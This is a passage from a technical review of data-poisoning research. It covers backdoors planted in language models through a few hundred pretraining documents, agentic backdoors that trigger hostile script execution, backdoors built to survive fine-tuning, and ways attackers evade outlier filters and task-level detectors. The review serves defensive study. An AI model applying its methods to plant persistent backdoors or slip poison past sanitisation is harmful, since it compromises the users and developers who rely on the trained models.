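The number of poisoned documents needed was "near-constant" but not identical across models. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by 400 or more in the others. The attack also took effect a little earlier in the larger models, after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents at 7 and 13 billion parameters, compared with 150 to 250 at 600 million. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

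### Count and percentage as measures of dose

A set of 250 poisoned documents is 0.025% of a corpus of one million documents and 0.00025% of a corpus of 100 million. An attacker who needed 250 documents in the smaller corpus would need 25,000 in the larger one if success depended on the percentage, but still only 250 if it depends on the count.

The one-parameter example from the discussion of label flipping suggests why the count could matter. There, poison moves $u$ from its correct value of 1 to $-1+2(1-\eta p)^n$ after $n$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and poison rate $p$. If the model reads each of $n$ documents once, then $pn$ is the number of poisoned documents, $N$, and for small $\eta p$

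$$u\approx -1+2e^{-\eta N}.$$

The effect on $u$ does not depend on the size of the corpus. With $\eta=0.01$, 250 poisoned documents move $u$ to −0.84 whether the corpus has one million documents or 100 million.

This works if nothing in the clean data pulls $u$ back, which is a reasonable assumption for a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, but less so for a false claim, such as that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest. A larger corpus contains more correct statements about the mountains, so the attacker may need more false ones to outweigh them. In that case the percentage would be the better measure, as it was for joint training in the same example. Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, so their results can't confirm this.

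The percentage of poisoned data also seems a more natural measure for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised perplexity on clean text with no trigger. The relative increase was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate. They prove that if the training loss varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$ around a well-defined optimum, $a$ should generally be 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the same poison rate can do different amounts of damage to different models.

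For backdoors, the count holds up well in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. Their fitted formula for the success rate $S$, with $n$ examples of which $\beta$ are poisoned, is

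$$S=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},\quad\text{so}\quad \beta=\frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)/\ln(1/S)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

For 80% success, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 raises $\beta$ by only about 17%. The formula is fitted to a limited range of data, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs still depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned ones needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. The worked example also predicts an increase, but a sixteenfold one, because $\eta$ and $N$ appear there only as a product. Packing many poisoned samples into the same batch also made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned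 data.

Documents also vary in length, and Anthropic notes that an attacker who can be sure of getting one web page into the training data could make that page longer. The two pretraining studies are therefore easier to compare by token count. The 100 documents that failed contained about 168,000 tokens, and the 250 that worked contained 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with one million tokens but not with 100,000. Although the documents were different, both results put the threshold for a gibberish backdoor at a few hundred thousand tokens.

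### Clean training after the poison

In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues spread the 250 poisoned documents over all of pretraining, so no clean stage followed. These experiments therefore show that a small number of documents can do damage, but they don't test whether the damage lasts. The researchers studied persistence separately, using a backdoor that makes Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German.

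Researchers resumed Pythia's pretraining from its halfway point with poisoned data until the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly during the clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the batches. Because they tested only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about which would make the backdoor last longest.

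In another test, they poisoned five whole batches near the end of pretraining and used clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. The model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

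Only five of the 143,000 batches were poisoned, but each held 1,024 samples, so the model saw 5,120 poisoned samples. The clean steps came at the end of the schedule, when the learning rate is lowest and training changes the weights least, so continued pretraining at a higher learning rate might remove the backdoor faster.

Clean fine-tuning was much more effective. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and put all the poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning. After 100,000 clean samples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

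They also simulated safety training against the German backdoor by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 were enough to bring it below 30%. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, but they did oppose the behaviour the attacker had taught. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would find it harder to choose such examples.

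### A backdoor that appears during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining could survive realistic fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that run commands on a user's computer. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a hostile script when it encounters a trigger. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

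One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some users' machines. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the agent, after all three clean stages, issued the hostile command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
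|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it can make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. The average rate per attempt could be much higher if the backdoor worked nearly every time on some prompts and never on others.

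The backdoor's success rate was low straight after pretraining and rose after clean SFT, a pattern not seen in the image experiments. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, and SFT taught it that format. For the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, success was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A test before fine-tuning would not have revealed most of the danger. Tests on ordinary prompts after fine-tuning would not have revealed it either, because the poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger and were about as capable as clean ones.

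Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary prose, stating the rule that links the trigger to the command, worked better in most configurations than example conversations like those of Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that clean fine-tuning teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about a particular path. This could also help explain why jailbreaking failed in 2024, when the clean data did address the harmful requests.

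A rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still sometimes succeeded in the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, but that result comes from a single run. These results therefore don't show that 250 documents can plant a lasting backdoor of this kind.

All three model sizes trained on the same corpus, with the same number and percentage of poisoned documents, and the larger models were still more vulnerable. This fits the results of Souly and colleagues. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, that could offset any dilution from extra clean training text. The three pretraining studies share two authors, Rando and Carlini, so they are not fully independent.

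### Repeated fine-tuning

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* describes the experiment closest to continual learning. The attacker adds a backdoor that makes a model refuse to answer, then publishes the model. A user fine-tunes it twice on clean data, first on the sentiment task that the attacker had poisoned, then on mathematics and programming.

The researchers compared four ways of planting the backdoor. BadNet uses a fixed trigger of rare tokens, and BadNet-CE chooses the trigger that best produces the refusal. BadEdit changes the weights directly. P-Trojan, the paper's own method, chooses a trigger whose backdoor-loss gradient points in nearly the same direction as the clean-task gradient. The table gives percentage success rates for the two largest of the three models.

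| Model and attack | At release | After clean sentiment data | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
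| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As with image classifiers, backdoors faded unless they were designed to last. The second round also replayed clean sentiment data, and P-Trojan achieved its perfect score on Qwen2.5-1.5B only with this replay.

Gradient alignment is a plausible reason why a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but it can't be the whole explanation. If $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, a small training step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about $-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$. When $g_b\cdot g_c$ is positive, learning the clean task also strengthens the backdoor. On the smallest model, the cosine similarity was positive for both P-Trojan (0.60) and BadNet (0.20), yet BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. This mismatch may arise because the researchers measured the gradients at the output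 of the last layer, not across all the weights.

This attacker controls the model's training before release, so the results are weak evidence of what someone who can only contribute data could do. In their work on learning from user feedback, Hillel and colleagues did not test whether the poisoning persists.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a poisoned language model is trained on a long sequence of tasks. Hu and colleagues used three clean stages after pretraining, and the P-Trojan experiments used two rounds of fine-tuning, whereas a deployed model might go through dozens of updates. These experiments also didn't test whether poisoning can make a language model lose one chosen skill while keeping the rest, as the label-flipping and gradient-matching attacks did with image classifiers.

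## What outlier filters catch and miss

Because poison can outlast later clean training, it is best removed before the model trains on it. An outlier filter scores every training sample by how little it resembles the others, then discards the highest scorers until it reaches its removal budget. The operator doesn't need to know what the attack is or have data from earlier tasks. In PACOL, Liu and Ditzler tested four such filters on mislabelled samples from an old task and on clean-label samples they had altered by gradient matching.

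### How each filter chooses samples

Every filter needs the images as lists of numbers. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list that represents image $x$.

Centre distance is the simplest. The filter averages the $n_y$ samples that carry each label $y$, then scores each sample by its distance from the average for its label:

$$c_y=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\phi(x_i),\qquad s(x_i)=\lVert \phi(x_i)-c_{y_i}\rVert .$$

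A zero with the label "one" is far from the average one, so it scores high.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. It relies on a similarity function, commonly $k(x,z)=e^{-\gamma\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(z)\rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. This function implicitly places the samples in a space with many more dimensions. There, the method looks for a plane with nearly all the samples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. Each sample then gets the value

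$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho ,$$

where training sets the weights $a_i$ and the offset $\rho$. A negative value means that the sample has too little in common with the rest and falls outside the boundary. A setting called $\nu$ caps the share of training samples outside, so the operator can use it as the removal budget.

Isolation forest splits the data at random until every sample is alone. Each cut splits the samples on one feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, at a random threshold between that feature's smallest and largest values. Suppose nine samples have values spread from 0 to 1 and a tenth has the value 10. The first cut has a 90% chance of falling between 1 and 10, which isolates the tenth sample, while separating the other nine takes several more cuts. The filter repeats this process many times and removes the samples that take the fewest cuts to isolate on average.

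Local outlier factor compares how isolated a sample is with how isolated its neighbours are. In a simplified form, let $r(x)$ be the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The score is $r(x)$ divided by the average $r$ of those neighbours. A sample 3 units from its neighbours scores 3 if they are 1 unit from theirs, while a sample inside an evenly spaced group scores about 1. This filter can find a sample just outside a dense group, which centre distance might miss. But if an attacker adds a hundred similar samples, they become each other's neighbours, so each may also score about 1.

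### Pixels, network features and t-SNE maps

The same filter can give very different results depending on $\phi$. Liu and Ditzler tried raw pixels, neural network features, and a t-SNE map for $\phi$.

Pixel distances work well for handwritten digits, because two 1s written in a similar way share most of their dark and light pixels. They work poorly for photographs, where an aeroplane and a bird against the same blue sky can be closer in pixel distance than two birds in different places.

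The features are the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Liu and Ditzler took them from the model after task 1, which a continual learner's operator would have. A network that has learned to tell aeroplanes from cars responds more to shapes and parts than to the colour of the background.

A t-SNE map reduces each image to a point, usually on a plane. For every image $i$, the method first spreads a total weight of one over the other images:

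$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

It then arranges the points so that images with a high weight for each other end up close together. The scale $\sigma_i$ adapts to each image's surroundings, so even an image far from all the others has a full set of neighbours, and the map draws it towards them.

A t-SNE map is a doubtful basis for finding outliers. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE map of a large dataset can't place a point farther from the rest than roughly 3.3 times their diameter, however remote it was in the original data. In practice the gap is usually far smaller. In their sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 1% were committing fraud. A standard linear projection kept most of the fraudsters apart from the other users, but t-SNE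 mixed them in. They also found that adding one well-placed point to 400 others could destroy the clusters in the map, so an attacker might be able to tamper with it.

### Mislabelled samples

For the digit test, Liu and Ditzler used only the zeros and ones of rotated MNIST. They took images from task 1, gave them wrong labels and added them to task 5. For the photo test, they took images from task 1 of split CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars) and added them to task 2 (birds and cats). Both tests used a poison rate of 1% and filters with removal budgets from 1% to 5%.

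Random removal is the natural baseline. Discarding 5% of the samples at random catches 5% of the poison on average. The table shows the percentage of mislabelled samples that each filter caught at a 5% removal budget.

| Filter | Digits, pixels | Digits, features | Digits, t-SNE | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, features | CIFAR-10, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
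| Centre distance | 98.5 | 96.4 | 64.4 | 10.3 | 57.6 | 9.4 |
| One-class machine | 67.1 | 66.0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Isolation forest | 76.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 11.6 | 59.4 | 10.3 |
| Local outlier factor | 19.2 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 10.1 |

On digits, the centre-distance filter using pixels caught nearly twenty times as many mislabelled images as random removal, missing only about two of 126. It also did well at a 1% budget, catching 58.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same filter using pixels caught only about twice as many as random removal. Using features instead of pixels raised the share caught from 10.3% to 57.6%, but 42 of the 100 mislabelled images remained in the training set.

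Part of centre distance's advantage on digits may come from its use of labels. The batch contains many correctly labelled zeros and ones, so a filter that ignores labels could spot the added images only by their different rotation. Liu and Ditzler don't specify whether the other three filters handled each label separately. On CIFAR-10, the added aeroplanes and cars differ from everything else in the batch, whatever their labels. When the filters used features on that dataset, centre distance did no better than isolation forest and only slightly better than the one-class machine.

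Local outlier factor never caught more than about a third of the mislabelled images, and it was the weakest filter in three of the table's six columns. Based on its formula, it should catch few mislabelled images if they resemble one another, since each would then have other poisoned images among its neighbours.

Isolation forest on t-SNE maps gave the most erratic results. At a 1% budget, it caught 91.3% of the mislabelled digits, the best result of any filter at that budget, but only 1.5% of the mislabelled photographs. Bergam and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out the good result, because t-SNE can preserve a well-separated group even though it understates how far away the group is. A map with two coordinates also suits isolation forest, which wastes many random cuts when most pixels carry no useful information. But an operator can't know beforehand whether a map of new data will separate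 the poison.

A simple label check would catch some mislabelled samples without an outlier filter. If a batch should contain only birds and cats, an image labelled "car" is suspicious whatever it shows. The attacker can evade this check by using only labels that belong to the current task.

### Clean-label samples

The filters did much worse against PACOL's own samples. The next table shows the percentage caught at a 5% budget in the same two settings.

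| Filter | Digits, pixels | Digits, features | Digits, t-SNE | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, features | CIFAR-10, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Centre distance | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| One-class machine | 17.9 | 18.2 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 57.7 | 2.3 |
| Isolation forest | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Local outlier factor | 7.5 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

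Apart from the one-class machine, every result is between 2% and 8%. Removing 5% of a batch at random would usually catch between one and nine of 100 poisoned images, so these filters provided little or no protection. On CIFAR-10 they all scored slightly below chance, so the altered images may look slightly more typical than clean ones.

The limit on pixel changes helps to explain this. If no pixel of a 784-pixel digit may change by more than 0.1, the whole image can move by at most $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Suppose the clean image was 6 units from its class centre and the change is at right angles to the line between them. The new distance is $\sqrt{6^2+2.8^2}\approx 6.6$, an increase of only 0.6. Ordinary differences in handwriting can easily change the distance by more than that.

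The one-class machine is the exception, catching 33.7% of the altered samples at a 1% budget and 57.7% at 5% with CIFAR-10 features. Liu and Ditzler call this surprising because the same filter did worse than centre distance on the easier task of detecting mislabelled digits. Centre distance and isolation forest rated the altered images as normal using the same features, which is also odd.

The one-class results may partly reflect how many samples the filter actually removed. On mislabelled digits with pixels, it caught 49.1% of the poisoned images at budgets of 1% and 2%, 49.2% at 3%, and 65.6% at 4%. If the filter stayed within its budget, the roughly 250 extra samples it removed between 1% and 3% contained almost no poison, while the next 130 or so contained about 20 poisoned images. On altered digits with pixels, the share caught also hardly changed, rising from 14.3% at a 1% budget to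 15.1% at 4%. An approximate solver for the one-class problem can put more samples outside the boundary than $\nu$ allows. If the filter discarded about 14% of the digits at a nominal 1% budget, catching 14% of the poison would be no better than chance.

Liu and Ditzler report how much poison each filter removed, but not how many clean samples it removed, which would show whether it did better than chance. The filter probably did on CIFAR-10, because removing samples at random would have meant discarding a third of the batch to get the same result, despite a nominal 1% budget.

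At face value, the one-class machine with features is the best all-round filter tested. At a 5% budget, it caught 66% of mislabelled digits, 18% of altered digits, 53% of mislabelled photographs and 58% of altered photographs.

### The cost of removal

A filter's catch rate doesn't directly give the poison rate that remains. Let $p$ be the original poison rate, $b$ the removal budget and $c$ the share of poison that the filter catches. The new rate is

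$$p'=p\,\frac{1-c}{1-b}.$$

Removing examples at random gives $c=b$ and leaves the poison rate unchanged. A filter that does worse than chance raises the rate slightly. For example, filtering by distance from the centre in pixel space would raise the poison rate in a batch of altered CIFAR-10 photographs from 1% to 1.01%.

Even in the best clean-label result, a useful filter discards many clean images. Each task in split CIFAR-10 has 10,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned at a 1% rate. At a 5% budget, the one-class machine removes 500 images. If 58 of those are poisoned, the other 442 are clean, and 42 poisoned images remain among the 9,500 left, a poison rate of about 0.44%.

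Most of the benefit comes from the first removals. At a 1% budget, the filter discards 66 clean images to catch 34 poisoned ones, or about two for each. The next 400 removals catch only 24 more and discard almost 16 clean images for each. An operator who doesn't know which tasks the attacker has poisoned has to filter every task, and in an unpoisoned task all 500 removed images are clean.

An outlier filter discards the least typical images, which may include rare but genuine examples that the model needs, such as a bird photographed from an unusual angle. A fair test of a filter would therefore report the model's accuracy after filtering, with and without poison.

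Liu and Ditzler did not retrain any model on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much harm the remaining poison does. On split CIFAR-10 it might do very little, because even 1% of altered samples caused a loss within the noise. In other settings, a poison rate of 0.44% could still matter. In the one-parameter example of label flipping with no penalty, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.44% delays the first wrong answer from about 690 training steps to about 1,570 but doesn't prevent it. With a penalty of strength 0.05, the same cut moves the final value of $u$ from 0.67 to 0.84, closer to the correct value of 1. A partial filter may therefore be more useful to a learner that already resists change.

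### Why a stream of tasks makes filtering harder

A continual learner routinely receives unfamiliar data. If an operator fitted a filter to the digits 0 and 1 and then ran it on a batch of 8s and 9s, it would mark nearly the whole batch as outliers. The operator therefore has to refit the filter to each new batch, and any poison in that batch helps define what counts as typical.

Comparing samples only within the batch doesn't fully solve the problem. A car's camera may record its first few snow scenes in a batch of mostly dry roads. These are outliers by any of the four definitions, but they may be the most useful new examples in the batch. Hu and Duan prove a related limit for whole tasks, showing that some frequent attacks are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change.

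Network features have a further weakness because they come from tasks the model has already learned. In Liu and Ditzler's CIFAR-10 test, the network had learned aeroplanes and cars, and the mislabelled images were also aeroplanes and cars, so it was well suited to recognising them among birds and cats. The share of poison caught, 50% to 60%, might be lower if the poison came from a task the network had not seen. An operator could avoid old features by training a network on the new batch, but that network would also learn from the poison.

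All four filters also assume that most of the data is clean. Suppose a class has 60 poisoned samples with the value 10 and 40 clean ones with the value 0. The class centre is at 6, so the poisoned samples are 4 units away and the clean ones are 6 units away, and the centre-distance filter would remove clean samples first.

Outlier filters can miss attacks that poison a whole class or task, as several attacks on continual learners do. In BAIT, the attacker blurs every image in half the classes, so no image is unusually blurry for its class. When Kluss and Bunzel labelled every handwritten 2 as "9", the average image labelled "9" was a 2. BrainWash alters every image in the new task. Pawlak and colleagues therefore test whole tasks, rather than single samples, for poison.

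### Attackers who plan for the filter

PACOL's samples got past most of the filters even though they weren't designed to evade them. An attacker who expects a filter can design samples to evade it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such filters rely on the assumption that poison lies far from clean data, and that an attacker can break this assumption by placing poisoned samples close together or optimising them to escape detection.

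Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used both methods against five filters. Two filters used centre distance and the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, a simpler relative of local outlier factor. The other three removed, respectively, samples that the model fitted badly, samples that were unusual along the line between the two class centres, and samples that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed 5% of every class.

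Placing poisoned samples close together defeats filters that measure each sample's distance to its neighbours. If an attacker adds six nearly identical samples, each one's fifth-nearest neighbour is very close, even if the group is far from all the clean data. Koh and colleagues prove that grouping need not weaken an attack on two common types of linear classifier with two classes. If the region that the filter accepts is fixed and convex, an attacker can match the effect of any set of poisoned samples with copies of just two, one for each class. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the copies, since an operator could easily delete exact duplicates.

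Grouping doesn't defeat centre distance, because a small group far from the centre is still far from the centre. Here the attacker chooses samples that do the most harm while staying within the accepted distance:

$$\max_{P}\;L(w^*;T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x)\le\tau\ \text{ for every }x\in P .$$

A small amount of poison barely moves the class centre, so before adding any, the attacker can use clean data to estimate which samples the filter will accept.

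These attacks raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, even with whichever of the five outlier filters worked best against the attack. Existing attacks that ignored the filters did not get past them. An outlier filter can therefore stop careless attackers but fail against careful ones, so testing it only with ordinary label flipping would overstate its protection.

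These results are limited to linear models trained once on a single dataset rather than on a sequence of tasks. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the operator's training procedure. Even with this knowledge, the attack had almost no effect on a classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, two well-separated classes. Changing the operator's training procedure also made the filter based on badly fitted samples much more effective, so an operator may gain some protection by keeping that procedure secret.

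An attacker could combine this approach with PACOL by adding the filter's threshold as a constraint on gradient matching. Liu and Ditzler did not test this combination, but their results suggest the attacker would mainly need it against a one-class machine with network features. The constraint would leave fewer ways to match the gradient, so the attack might do less damage.

### A filter built for continual learners

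*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (September 2026) proposes a filter that looks for a compact group of images, which is almost the opposite of an outlier. It assumes that images with the same trigger resemble one another more than ordinary images of a class do.

The filter first sets aside any sample whose label doesn't belong to the current task. It then splits each remaining class into two groups with k-means clustering, which assigns every sample to the nearer of two centres and adjusts the centres to make the distances small. For each group $H_k$ with centre $\mu_k$, it calculates the average distance

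$$d_k=\frac{1}{|H_k|}\sum_{x\in H_k}\lVert u(x)-\mu_k\rVert ,$$

where $u(x)$ is the image's feature list, scaled to length one. The filter keeps the group with the larger $d_k$ and marks the more compact one as suspicious. The features come from a pretrained network that stays fixed throughout, so they depend neither on the learner's old tasks nor on poison in the stream.

The filter has no fixed limit on how many samples it can remove, and it can mark a large part of a clean class as suspicious. If k-means splits 1,000 clean dog photographs into groups of 700 and 300, the filter must mark one group, and it could be the larger one. It leaves a class intact only if the clustering fails, the class has too few samples, or the smaller group has more than 35% of the samples and the class is not much larger than the others. To limit the loss of clean samples, the learner later corrects the labels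 of suspicious samples where it can and restores those whose gradients are consistent with clean training.

An attacker can also exploit the exemption for evenly split classes. If the attacker puts a trigger on 40% of a class without making the class larger, and k-means separates those images perfectly, the filter keeps all of them. The filter does better if the attacker adds mislabelled images from elsewhere until they make up 40% of the class, because the class then grows to about 1.7 times its original size, above the limit of 1.5 times the median.

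The paper reports that its complete system outperforms existing continual learners on several backdoor benchmarks. That system also gives each task its own small network and corrects suspicious labels, so its overall accuracy doesn't measure how much poison the filter catches.

The filter assumes that poisoned samples form a tight group, which suits a fixed trigger better than the samples in PACOL, which share no trigger and needn't cluster. It might also miss Kang and colleagues' triggers, which differ from image to image. It is better suited to detecting the tight groups that Koh and colleagues used to fool neighbour-based filters. Running it alongside a centre-distance filter would make evasion harder, but would discard more clean samples than either filter alone.

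## Checking whole tasks and the proved limits of defence

Outlier filters can miss an attack that poisons a whole task. The operator can instead train on the batch and measure how much the model changes. If the change is larger than a clean task should cause, the operator restores a saved copy.

### Save, train, test, roll back

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence against their own single-task attacks. The operator saves the model's weights before each task, trains as usual, and then tests for poison. If the test is positive, the operator restores the saved weights and moves on to the next task.

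The test measures how far the network's internal activations have moved. The operator runs the same images through the saved model and the newly trained one, averages the activations in each layer, and calculates the distance $d_l$ between the two averages for layer $l$. The running total of these distances rises from the first layer to the last, and the test uses the angle $\alpha$ of that rise. With $L$ layers spaced one unit apart,

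$$\tan\alpha=\frac{d_2+d_3+\dots+d_L}{L-1}.$$

Since $L$ is fixed, a larger angle means more total movement in the layers after the first. Suppose a clean task moves the averages in four layers by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The total rises by 1.2 over the three steps after the first layer, which gives an angle of about 22°. A poisoned task that moved every layer twice as far would give about 39°.

To set the threshold, the operator picks an early task, assumes it is clean, and trains on it several times with different random seeds. The simplest threshold is the largest angle from these runs. The researchers ran their experiments on CIFAR-100, setting the threshold on the second task and poisoning the fourth.

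An attacker who poisoned the task used to set the threshold could raise it and make later attacks harder to detect. The test also works only if clean tasks change the model by similar amounts. All the tasks in the experiments had ten classes from the same set of photographs, so the results don't show how the detector would treat a legitimate but very different task, such as a car's first drive in snow.

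### How many clean tasks the detector rejects

The detector, using the largest clean angle as its threshold, caught 80% of BASE attacks, which corrupt every image in a task, and 60% of BAIT attacks, which corrupt half of the classes. Its accuracy across clean and poisoned tasks combined was 92.3% for BASE and 86.2% for BAIT. Pawlak and colleagues state that 8% of the tasks were poisoned.

These figures imply that 80 of every 1,000 tasks would be poisoned and 920 clean. In the BASE test, the detector would catch 64 of the poisoned tasks and judge 923 tasks correctly in total, so it would accept 859 clean tasks and wrongly reject 61. The same calculation for BAIT gives 106 false alarms.

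The two numbers should be equal if both tests used the same clean tasks and threshold. The paper's appendix explains the mismatch. It gives the detector's accuracy on clean tasks in the BAIT test as 97.8%, which means only about 20 false alarms among 920 clean tasks. If $q$ is the share of poisoned tasks and $r$ the share of attacks caught, total accuracy is

$$0.978\,(1-q)+r\,q.$$

Both reported totals then give a $q$ of about 31%, not the stated 8%. These totals and the results for the other thresholds in the next table fit a test set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. The 8% therefore doesn't seem to describe the tasks behind these results, and 20 is a better estimate of the false alarms than 61 or 106.

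The table compares four ways of setting a threshold from the clean angles. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the angles. The last column applies each false-alarm rate to 1,000 tasks, 80 of which are poisoned.

| Threshold | BASE caught | BAIT caught | Clean tasks accepted | False alarms per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 80% | 60% | 97.8% | 20 |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 97.8% | 20 |
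| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 91.1% | 82 |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 80.0% | 184 |

The 90th percentile gave the best balance, but the researchers compared the thresholds on the same tasks they used for the reported results, so it might do less well on new ones. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. If there were 45 clean tasks, 97.8% means the detector wrongly rejected one. A 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 12%, or from about one false alarm to nearly 110 among 920 clean tasks.

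False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one task in every 1,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 2.2% would reject about 22 clean tasks in every 1,000, and automatic rollback would discard everything the model learned from them. A person could inspect each rejected task's data before the operator discards it.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector only on image corruptions that affect all or half of a task's classes. A few mislabelled zeros among thousands of eights and nines might not shift the average activations enough to raise an alarm, even though such samples did severe damage in PACOL. When the detector catches a poisoned task, restoring the weights completely removes the poison's effect on them. An operator who uses replay or EWC would also have to discard any stored samples and importance values from the rejected task.

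### Defences against hidden triggers

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, a doctoral dissertation (Umer, 2023), proposes defending against backdoors without trying to find the poisoned samples. The operator trains the model on its own random, clearly visible pattern, which is meant to overpower the attacker's faint one. For the defence to work, the operator would presumably also have to add the visible pattern to each test image before the model classifies it.

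The defence exploits the attacker's need for secrecy. A pattern that people can't see, such as the faint frame in Umer and Polikar's earlier attack, should be a weaker trigger than one that doesn't have to be hidden. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger's shape, size or position, or which task the attacker wants to harm. A journal article with the same title, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), reports considerable improvements on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

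Those experiments used learners with stored or generative replay. The article describes the defence as independent of the learning method, but that claim needs testing on EWC and similar methods, which were just as vulnerable to the faint frame. An attacker willing to use a visible trigger would also avoid the weakness the defence exploits. The defence has no obvious use against label flipping or BAIT, which harm ordinary images without any trigger.

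Long training creates a different problem, called backdoor leakage in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022). In federated learning, a central server trains a model on updates from many clients without seeing their data. Most defences remove a large share of the malicious updates in each round but let a few through. Over 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten characters, with 3% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence the researchers tested.

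Removing most of the poison only delays the damage, as in the one-parameter example without a penalty, so it helps little if training never stops.

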